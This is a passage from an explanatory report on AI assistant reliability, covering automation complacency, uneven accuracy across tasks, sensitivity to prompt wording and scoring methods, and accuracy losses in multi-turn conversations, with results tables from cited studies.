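People did much better with the alternating automation. After the fourth block, they caught more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while people with constant automation still caught far fewer. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned the automation off to simulate a complete breakdown. People who had worked with constant automation improved but did not catch up.

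Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the constant automation caught 87.5 or 56.25 percent of malfunctions. The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. But it does show that two aids with similar average reliability could lead to very different results if the reliability of one was constant and that of the other varied.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the full results of two experiments with 40 people. People were worse at catching the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied, but only after about 20 minutes and only when they had other tasks. When they only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or not.

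The researchers called the effect complacency. They had predicted it, reasoning that people quickly form an opinion of something that always behaves the same way and then stop paying close attention. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found it in both experts and beginners when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that practice alone does not eliminate it.

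An aid with constant reliability can still be better than no aid. Onnasch and colleagues tested warning lights that each had a fixed detection rate, and every group with a light did better than the group without one.

The average can also mislead. An aid whose reliability alternates between 56.25 and 87.5 percent averages just above the supposed 70 percent threshold, but is well below it half the time. The same could happen with an AI assistant whose provider updates it every few weeks. Someone who uses it between phone calls, and has found it dependable for months, may be slow to notice that an update has made it worse.

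### What the single figure did well

A single figure can still be useful. When Rein and colleagues compared four measures of an aid's performance, only overall reliability had a statistically significant correlation with how much the aid helped. That correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations for hit rate (the share of real events that the aid caught) and positive predictive value were both 0.18, which could easily have arisen by chance.

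The sign of the correlation between false alarm rate and how much an aid helped depended on four extreme results. With them included, the correlation was −0.41, just short of significance, which suggested that aids with more false alarms helped less. When Rein and colleagues removed them, it became +0.42.

Two aids in their data show why the more specific measures did poorly. In a visual search experiment, only 23 percent of one aid's alerts were true, but people did much better with it than without it (d = 1.02 and 1.84). In a detection task, the other aid caught just 40 percent of the targets and most of its alerts were false, yet it gave people a small to moderate benefit (d = 0.43 and 0.50). A buyer looking only at positive predictive value would probably have rejected both aids. Their overall reliability was 75 and 95 percent, so the 70 percent rule would correctly have accepted them.

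Overall reliability did this well even though the experiments measured it inconsistently. Some counted no correct rejections, while in others correct rejections made up as much as 95 percent of all cases. Overall reliability had a slight advantage, because Rein and colleagues could calculate it for all 34 comparisons but had hit rate and positive predictive value for only 30, and false alarm rate for 22. It also reflects both misses and false alarms, whereas hit rate leaves out false alarms and positive predictive value leaves out misses. Rein and colleagues tested each measure separately, and two of the specific measures together might have predicted the benefit better than any one alone.

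The single figure also predicts fairly well how often people follow an aid. Schuler and Yang, in *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, combined results from eight publications on people who followed an aid without checking the raw information. For each 10-point rise in overall reliability, people followed the aid about 8 points more often. The specific measures were only slightly better predictors. Compliance rose about 8 points for each 10-point rise in positive predictive value, and reliance rose about 9 points for each 10-point rise in negative predictive value.

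Schuler and Yang still recommend that researchers publish the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, not just overall reliability. Readers can calculate overall reliability from those four numbers, but a buyer who knew only that an aid was 60 percent reliable could not tell which of Dixon and colleagues' two aids it was.

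## How much does an assistant's accuracy change from one kind of task to another?

Dixon and colleagues compared two aids that only watched a gauge, and describing them still took more than one number. An open-ended assistant has thousands of jobs, and its performance is jagged, meaning that it fails at some tasks that look no harder to people than the ones it does well. One figure could serve both the office manager and the bookkeeper if the assistant did all its jobs about equally well, because the mix of requests would then hardly matter.

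### The consultants' experiment

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model when the results were first released in September 2023. All the consultants first did a task without AI to measure their starting level. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups, which worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good requests.

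About half of the consultants did up to 18 tasks involved in planning a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into types of customer and drafting a press release. The others had to tell a fictional company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth. Their spreadsheet seemed complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

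| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: share who chose correctly | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence of the advice (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 improved consultants' work on the shoe but made them more likely to choose the wrong brand. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the experiment, explains that GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and that consultants tended to follow its answer. The consultants' advice also became more persuasive, and graders who did not know the right answer rated the advice written with GPT-4 as more coherent even when it recommended the wrong brand.

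The experiment is good evidence that such gaps exist, but it cannot show how common they are in consultants' work, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the tasks after trying them on GPT-4. They kept shoe tasks that GPT-4 did well from simple requests, and they designed the brand case so that anyone who pasted in the instructions would get a wrong answer. They acknowledge that having only one task of the second kind is a limitation.

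The figures also describe people working with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone may have done much worse on the brand case. By the simple model used earlier for the 70 percent threshold, if GPT-4's advice there was always wrong, consultants who were right 84 percent of the time without it would drop to 71 percent by following it only about one time in six.

Newer models still have weaknesses in consulting work, though the evidence is more limited. Catalant's *The Expertise Ceiling* tested 2026 models on specialised assignments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did best on operational problems such as planning warehouses and schedules. On the complex ones, models often overlooked physical constraints or proposed solutions that cost too much for the problem. Catalant supplies companies with human experts, so it has a commercial interest in finding such limits.

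### Easy questions that went wrong

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined how accuracy varies from question to question. They tested 32 models, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, the geography of cities, science, and practical text-processing tasks, such as extracting the domain from an email address. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people that others would expect to get it wrong.

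In almost every comparison, models did worse on average as questions got harder for people. But they also failed on some of the easiest questions, so there was no level of difficulty at which users could safely stop checking answers. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60 percent accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. It showed no clear gain on easy questions, although it was almost perfect on the easiest science questions.

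Zhou and colleagues also separated wrong answers from answers that avoided the question. Early models often avoided questions. The larger models, which developers had also trained to follow instructions, were right more often, but they were much more likely to give a wrong answer that sounded sensible. On difficult questions, people who checked the answers often missed such errors.

As models improve, their errors can become harder to anticipate. Early language models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so people didn't use them for arithmetic. Once a model can add fifty-digit numbers, people may start using it as a calculator, with no reason to expect a mistake on 3,913 + 92.

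In a later collection of examples, Zhou and colleagues found the same problems in models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They picked the examples by hand, so the collection shows that these failures still occurred but not how often.

### Success rates in 2026

Test results published in 2026 are more mixed. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, used 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's national college entrance exam. Roughly half a million students sit the exam each year, and the examiners publish the percentage who got each of these problems wrong. These percentages measure how hard each problem is for people, whereas most mathematics tests rely on their writers' opinion of difficulty.

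The researchers ran each model in two ways, one where it answered almost immediately and one where it could first write out thousands of words of working, which developers call reasoning.

| Model | Almost immediate answer | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.8% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.4% | 99.4% |

The scores of all three models depended far more on this setting than on which company made them. Someone using GPT-5.1 for mathematics could find it nearly useless or excellent depending on the setting, which the product may choose for them.

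Park and colleagues also found that some pairs of models had nearly the same score but failed on different problems. In such a pair, one model failed mainly on the problems that students failed, while the other solved the hardest problems but made mistakes on ones that most students could do. Extra reasoning sometimes caused these mistakes by replacing a correct answer to an easy problem with a wrong one. A teacher choosing between the two models by score would see almost no difference, but the second would be much harder to supervise.

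In other tests, the questions that were hard for models were also hard for people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) covers 160 problems in abductive reasoning, or inferring the most likely explanation from incomplete evidence. People were right 85 percent of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got right, but only 49 percent of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong.

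Dutch word puzzles fit both descriptions. *The Shared Word* (2026) sorted the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. The success rate of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rose steadily as the puzzles got easier for people:

| Correct human judgments | GPT-4o's success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 31.8% |
| 1 of 3 | 45.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 62.6% |
| 3 of 3 | 78.1% |

That is a range of 46 percentage points within one kind of puzzle. But the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles in the top row, where all three human judgments had failed. The researchers went through these puzzles by hand and could not find a single reason for its success.

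An assistant with a very high average score can also be weaker at some kinds of task. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports almost perfect scores on multiple-choice questions, with no detectable difference between the two languages tested. The remaining errors clustered in questions about recent, still-changing knowledge and questions that required Bayesian reasoning (revising a probability given new evidence). A genetic counsellor who mostly wanted help calculating a family's risk would probably see a higher error rate than the average.

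How ordinary a question sounds is also a poor guide to whether an assistant will answer it correctly. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday questions with a hidden catch. In the title's example, the car wash is close enough to walk to, but the car has to get there too. How natural a question sounded had almost no correlation with how hard it was for the models (r = −0.06). The weaker models tended to fail on the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the most unusual pattern of failures. Someone who switches assistants may therefore have to learn which kinds of questions the new one gets wrong.

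Each of these tests covers one subject and has its own questions and scoring, so their results don't combine into a profile of any one assistant. Zhao stresses that a test score is not a failure rate in actual use. The tests also mostly count answers as right or wrong, so they can't show whether today's models still decline questions as rarely as those of 2023 did.

Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for exceptional school students, but still struggled to reason about physical space.

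### Where the unevenness comes from

One proposed cause of the variation in accuracy between tasks is uneven training. A language model learns through many small adjustments to its internal settings, each of which improves its performance on some piece of training material. Shu (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treats the total amount of adjustment as limited. Shu proves that if most of it keeps going to a few skills, because the training data or goals favour them, the gains across skills must differ by at least a certain amount. The proof holds within Shu's mathematical model, which may or may not describe real assistants well.

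The errors in medical genetics fit this account, since older training text will be of little help where knowledge is still changing. But uneven data cannot be the whole explanation, because every model's training data includes a great deal about cars and car washes.

A second cause is that some answers are much easier to check than others. Developers now train models partly by giving them problems, checking the answers automatically and reinforcing whatever led to the correct ones. This works for a sum or a computer program, but no automatic check can establish that a letter of condolence is right. Andrej Karpathy, an AI developer whom Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, argues that models "spike" in ability around subjects where such checks are possible.

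The Olympiad results fit this argument, since a computer can check many mathematical answers with very little computation. The argument has a harder time explaining why leading systems had trouble counting objects in a picture, because a count is just as easy to check once someone has labelled the picture. Checkable answers may not help much unless developers also include such problems in the training.

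Task length is a third cause, and it would produce differences in accuracy even if an assistant were equally good at everything. An assistant that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will complete 90 percent of ten-step tasks but only 37 percent of hundred-step tasks.

A single weak step can have a similar effect. If nine steps succeed 99 percent of the time and the tenth only 60 percent, the whole job succeeds 55 percent of the time (0.99^9 × 0.60). Two jobs that look almost identical can have very different success rates because one includes a step the assistant does badly.

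Real assistants can correct some of their mistakes, so the decline may be less steep than this. However, Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems in early 2026 were weak at recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work. They also report that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, could by then reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

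Some failures have little to do with skill. In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, 2025), Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants' experiment, describes a project that used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive summaries of medical evidence. The job took two days instead of an estimated twelve years of human work, and GPT-4.1 was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data, as human reviewers routinely do. Giving it an email account would change its success rate on that last step without any change to the model.

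These explanations are difficult to test on a commercial assistant because researchers rarely know which intermediate steps it uses to reach an answer. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) avoids this problem with an artificial task for a small network. The network saw a series of boards covered in numbers and had to predict what kind of board would come next. The right prediction depended on a sum from the current board and information carried over from earlier ones.

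As the network learned to predict, it also learned to calculate the sums, but only unevenly, which explained some of its wrong predictions. Training that rewards only the final result may leave gaps in the skills that result depends on. The experiment left other errors unexplained, and commercial models are far larger, so this is at most a clue to why assistants fail.

### Is jaggedness just a mismatch with human expectations?

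One could object that an assistant's abilities seem uneven only because people judge it by what a human would find hard. A calculator is excellent at long division and can't write poetry, but nobody finds that strange because nobody expects otherwise. Dell'Acqua and colleagues define jaggedness roughly by comparison with expectations based on human abilities.

The objection has some support. People's and models' success on the abductive reasoning problems correlated strongly (0.67), so a good part of the unevenness there came from some problems being harder than others for both. People's accuracy is uneven too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and 46 language models answered everyday questions about cause and effect. Changing a single word reversed or altered the right answer, and both groups had trouble with similar changes. The people were moderately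 consistent when they saw the same questions again, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of their errors.

But how hard a problem is for people leaves much of the variation in models' accuracy unexplained. On the Korean exam, students' error rates accounted for only 18 percent of the variation across problems when models used extended reasoning. This may be partly because several models got nearly every problem right, which left little variation to explain.

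The objection also matters less for a reliability figure than it seems to. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats uneven performance and the difficulty of seeing where a system is weak as separate problems. Better expectations would solve only the second. If the bookkeeper knew how often the assistant got tax questions wrong, they could check those answers or ask someone else. But the gap between its success rates on tax and rewriting would remain, and a single figure would still hide it.

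Asking the assistant how hard a question is would not be a dependable substitute for human judgment. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, models rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. They could identify the very hardest questions, but otherwise their ratings had little to do with whether they later answered correctly. Adding a red herring to the questions hurt performance most on those the models had rated as easy.

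### Does it shrink as models improve?

On some tests, the unevenness has almost disappeared. With extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got about two of the 339 Korean exam problems wrong, so its accuracy could not have differed much between easy and hard ones. Mollick notes that until recently, language models were famously unable to do mathematics.

Mollick doubts that AI assistants will surpass people at every task. One of his main examples is memory, since language models do not permanently learn from new tasks as a person does, and this had improved very little by the end of 2025. He attributes a more optimistic view to the writer Tomas Pueyo, in which AI improves quickly while human ability stays roughly the same, so an assistant may eventually surpass people even at the things it does worst.

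Assistants also don't improve at every task at once. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists earlier findings that larger models can do worse than smaller ones on certain tests, and that more reasoning can lower accuracy. Shu's theory implies that making a model bigger won't necessarily even out its abilities if the training goals stay narrow, although training aimed at a neglected skill could revive it. Mollick expects progress to come in sudden jumps, as companies find a weakness that is holding their products back and concentrate on fixing it. After such a jump, last year's success rate for one class of task can be badly out of date, while the rates for other classes have hardly changed.

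Whether the gaps are shrinking also depends on how one measures them. Suppose an assistant's success rate rises from 90 to 99.9 percent on one kind of task and from 60 to 95 percent on another. The gap between the two rates falls from 30 percentage points to about 5. But the assistant used to fail four times as often on the second kind of task as on the first, and now it fails fifty times as often. The user is better off on both kinds of task but has more reason than before to know which kind they are asking for.

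People also change what they ask of assistants as the assistants improve. Nobody gave sums to a model that failed at 20 + 183, and few people will hand over a week's bookkeeping until an assistant can manage an afternoon's. If users move on to harder work as easier work becomes dependable, the overall failure rate they see could stay much the same even while the assistant gets better at every task.

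## How much does reliability depend on how the user asks?

A test score usually rests on a single wording of each question. Users choose their own words, leave out details, and often add them only after seeing a poor answer. If the bookkeeper asks whether a client can deduct the cost of a laptop, the assistant's success may depend on how they phrase the question, whether they ask it in one message or five, and whether they know that the purchase date matters.

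A prompt is the text a model receives, and prompt sensitivity is a change in the correctness of the model's answers when someone rewords or reformats a request without changing its meaning. Leaving out a fact, such as the purchase date in a bookkeeper's question, doesn't count because it changes the request.

### Wording and layout

A prompt's layout alone could make a large difference to the accuracy of 2023 models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues tested several models on 53 tasks, such as sorting short passages by the kind of stereotype they contain. They changed only details such as the capitalization of a label, the punctuation after it, or whether the options began with (A) or [A]. For each task, they sampled ten layouts and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest.

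The largest gap was 76 percentage points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. But the median gap was only 7.5 points, and for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, it was 6.4. These figures come from only ten layouts, and trying more would probably have widened the typical gap.

No prompt layout was best for every model, so changing the layout could also change which model scored higher. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with the much larger LLaMA-2-70B. When one model led by at least 2 points in one layout, there was a 14 percent chance that the other model would lead by at least 2 points in a different layout.

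Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, similarly audited small models that anyone can download. They gave each model five tests, with five versions of the instructions for each test, including one that paraphrased them and another that added worked examples. The table shows the gap between the best and worst versions on two of the tests, for five of the ten models in this comparison. It leaves out one version, which changed the answer format and caused a separate scoring problem.

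| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Gap on film reviews (points) | Gap on hard exam questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 | 20.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.1 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 8.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 7.0 | 91.6 | 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 50.0 | 1.4 |

When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, Phi-4-mini's accuracy varied by 8 points and Mistral-7B's by 50. On the exam questions, Mistral-7B's accuracy varied less than Phi-4-mini's, but it got only about a quarter of them right, so its accuracy had less room to fall. A single sensitivity score for a model would therefore depend on the task, just as a single reliability figure does.

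The audit found no dependable link between a model's sensitivity and its size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The correlation ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 depending on the test, and with only ten models, none of these values was statistically significant. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), however, reports that larger models are less sensitive. Both results could be true if size reduces sensitivity within one developer's family of models but differences between families are larger. Karmakar and Chatterjee had only one or two models from each family, so they could not test this.

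### When the scoring is at fault

DeepSeek-R1-7B's gap of almost 92 points on film reviews looks suspicious. A gap that large means its worst score was below 9 percent, while guessing between the two possible answers would be right about half the time. One likely explanation is that the scoring software failed to recognise the model's answers.

Karmakar and Chatterjee show how this can happen on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Their software read only the first character of each answer, which was supposed to be the letter of an option. One version of the instructions told models to reason before answering, so their answers began with words such as "The" or "Looking", and the software marked them wrong even when the conclusion was right. Apparent accuracy fell by 72 to 88 percent across the five main models, and four of them scored worse than guessing.

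Karmakar and Chatterjee then rescored the same answers with software that searched for phrases such as "Final answer". On average, this recovered 94 percent of the lost accuracy.

Such errors may explain much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research, according to Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven models with 12 sets of instructions. A common way to score multiple-choice tests ignores the model's written answer and uses the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model checked Gemma-2's written answers against the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

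Sclar and colleagues also scored mainly by probability, so some of the large gaps they found may have the same cause. An office manager sees only the written answer, so the second method is closer to what the manager would experience.

But better scoring doesn't remove the problem. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the model's answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, with all 12 sets of instructions. For 73 percent of the questions, the model was either right all 12 times or wrong all 12 times. The share was 88 percent for short factual questions but only 52 percent for graduate-level science. Hua and colleagues regard this as evidence of stability, but for about a quarter of the questions overall, whether the model was right depended on the instructions.

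### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Rewording the questions gives a similar result. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase questions from four tests, and used automatic checks to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. They then compared 13 models' answers to the different wordings, with the models set to avoid random variation. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

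| Type of question | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| School mathematics | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

On short factual questions, rewording lowered average accuracy by less than one point, but almost 30 percent of the questions had mixed results across wordings. The average barely changed because rewording made some answers worse and about as many better. A company with thousands of employees could therefore estimate overall accuracy fairly well from one wording per question, but an employee with one question could still get a wrong answer because of how they phrased it.

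Some of these differences may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. When people checked about 1,250 pairs of questions, their agreement was 92 to 98 percent, depending on the test. A few paraphrases may therefore be bad, but probably not enough to explain mixed results on almost a third of the factual questions.

One possible remedy is to have the model reword the question several times before it answers. Faghih and colleagues tried this on factual questions, and six of seven models gave more correct answers. But the gains were small, and some models also gave many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9 to 12 percent, while its wrong answers rose from 40 to 68 percent because it declined far fewer questions.

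Larger models in the experiment were steadier, as were models that reasoned at length before answering. Newer models still have the problem, though the evidence on them is more scattered. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), reordering the facts in a logic problem changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Completely rewriting the facts lowered GPT-5's accuracy by a further 11 points.

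The same experiments show that average accuracy can barely change even when many individual results do. When the researchers added irrelevant facts, GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 14.8 percent of problems and from wrong to right on 14.6 percent, so its average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

Rewording also affects routine office work. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Under three rewordings of the instructions, it kept its original label in 84 to 89 percent of cases. A count of exposed jobs based on these labels might change little, but a person who looked up their own job could get the opposite answer.

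Results for open-ended requests are mixed. *AlienBench* (2026) scored models' descriptions of alien creatures for novelty, using six versions of one request that swapped words such as "imagine" and "picture". GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 depending on the wording. It scored below Claude Opus 5.5 on four wordings and above it on two. Each average covered only ten descriptions, so some of the variation could be chance. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about what to attend to first and found no reliable average shift in the choices of four models. Neither experiment measured correctness, so neither can show whether the newest models are more reliable when users reword a question.

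Better wording also has limits. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 percent of the error. All the models shared much of the remaining error, so a headteacher could not have fixed that part by rewording the request or switching models.

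### Requests that unfold over a conversation

People often explain what they want over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the effect of this by splitting complete requests into pieces. In one request, the user asks how long a boy called Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready, then adds one fact per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give 3 hours.

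Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Another language model played the user and decided which fact to reveal next. As a control, they also listed all the facts in one message. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100.

| Task | Original request | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a short program | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
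| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Giving commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captioning a table of data | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, scores fell by an average of 39 percent when a request was split into pieces and sent in separate messages. When the same pieces came in one message, scores stayed at about 95 percent of the original, so dividing the request into pieces did not cause most of the loss. Models often guessed the missing details, answered too early, and relied too heavily on their earlier answers. In a smaller test with two models, performance also dropped when the request came in just two messages.

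Results also became less predictable. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times, and the gap between the better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on average. Scores in the best runs fell by only 16 percent, so a user who gets a poor answer this way may have asked for something the model can do.

Repeating the facts at the end of a conversation only partly helps. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59 when the facts came one at a time, 77 when a final message then repeated them all, and 91 when they were all in one message from the start. This suggests that once a conversation has gone wrong, starting a new one with a complete request works better than continuing to correct the old one.

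The simulated users were unlike real ones. They never revealed more than one fact at a time, which is probably harder for the model than most conversations. But they also stayed on topic and supplied every necessary fact by the end. Laban and colleagues think the losses are probably larger in real use.

Newer models do better when the only difficulty is that users give details gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), simulated users also changed details they had already given and switched from one task to a related one. The table shows the effect on GPT 5.5 when each kind of change happened twice.

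| | School mathematics | Database queries | Searching for information | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request in one message | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details arrive gradually | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| User changes details | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| User switches task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

GPT 5.5 lost 3 points in mathematics when details arrived gradually, but 19 points when it had to search for information. Switching tasks lowered scores more in mathematics and database work. The test included only 50 software problems, so a 4-point difference in software is two problems.

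Some of the worst results partly reflect the rules of the test. With all three kinds of change, GPT 5.1's success rate at fixing software fell from 72 percent to zero. Tack and colleagues had limited the model to 100 actions (such as opening a file) per message, and it easily used them all. The same model might have a different success rate in a product with a different limit.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models on questions that required several steps, with and without a search system. Searching improved their answers, but they still did worse when a question came in pieces than when it came all at once, partly because the pieces led the system to find different documents. The search method that performed best also had the largest drop in performance when questions came in pieces.

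The problem doesn't affect every model equally. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether assistants still used evidence from earlier material as the state of the conversation changed. On this task, GPT-5, a strong model, deteriorated by only 3 percent, while five models that anyone can download deteriorated by 43 to 100 percent.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used questions and follow-ups from real patients instead of simulated users. GPT-5's average score fell from 75 out of 100 on the first question to 59 on the second, and GPT-4o's fell from 58 to 50. The follow-ups were different questions and may have been harder, so the conversation itself may not have caused all of this decline.

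### What users know to say

An assistant may be more reliable for specialists because they know which words to use. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected one model's answers to 12,000 requests, each in 11 versions. Answers were better and varied less in quality when requests contained technical terms and explicit instructions. For example, "Validate function parameters" is less ambiguous to a model than "Check the inputs". Rewriting coding requests in this way reduced the variation in quality by about 41 percent.

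Some versions contained deliberate typing errors, vagueness or irrelevant background, so these results reflect more than changes in wording that keep the same meaning. Good scores may also vary less simply because they are close to the maximum. Still, a programmer would naturally write the clearer request, while a beginner might not know what a parameter is.

A patient may not know which symptoms matter. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read descriptions of everyday medical problems as if they were the patient. They had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name any conditions that might explain the symptoms.

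Three doctors wrote the ten cases and agreed on the right action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the three models.

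| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full case: chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model given the full case: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talking to a participant: mentioned a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

When given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, and the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the group without an assigned model. The models identified the right action in 56.3 percent of cases on average. People using them did so in less than 44.2 percent, which was not significantly different from the group without an assigned model.

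Success dropped at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69 percent of conversations, partly because participants had not told the models enough. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants gave only part of the necessary information at first, and 7 of those added symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

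Success then fell from 69 percent in the conversation to less than 35 percent in the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were relevant. The share was only slightly higher in participants' final lists, at 39 percent, so participants had little success in picking out the good suggestions.

The way Bean and colleagues scored the conditions may exaggerate the gap between the models and the people using them. They counted an answer as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, and they didn't penalize wrong ones. Participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list would have had more chances to be right. This problem doesn't affect the choice of action, where the gap was smaller but still about 12 points.

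Wording mattered here too. Two participants described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and their participants read about invented illnesses rather than feeling ill themselves. Newer models may do better, especially if they ask about missing symptoms as a doctor would. But higher scores on medical exams would not be enough to show this, because the models sometimes scored above 80 percent on exam questions about the same conditions for which people using them scored below 20 percent.

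Simulated patients were a poor substitute for real ones. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than people did, and its results did not predict which cases people would find difficult. Laban et al. and Tack et al. also used simulated users, so their experiments are better evidence that conversations can cause failures than of how often real people experience such failures.

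### Whose reliability is it?

If success depends on how people ask, both the shares and the success rates in the earlier formula for reliability need a label for the user, u:

Rᵤ = Σ wᵤᵢsᵤᵢ

wᵤᵢ is the share of user u's requests that fall in task class i, and sᵤᵢ is the success rate on those requests. Zhao says that a model of reliability must describe variation in wording, among other things.

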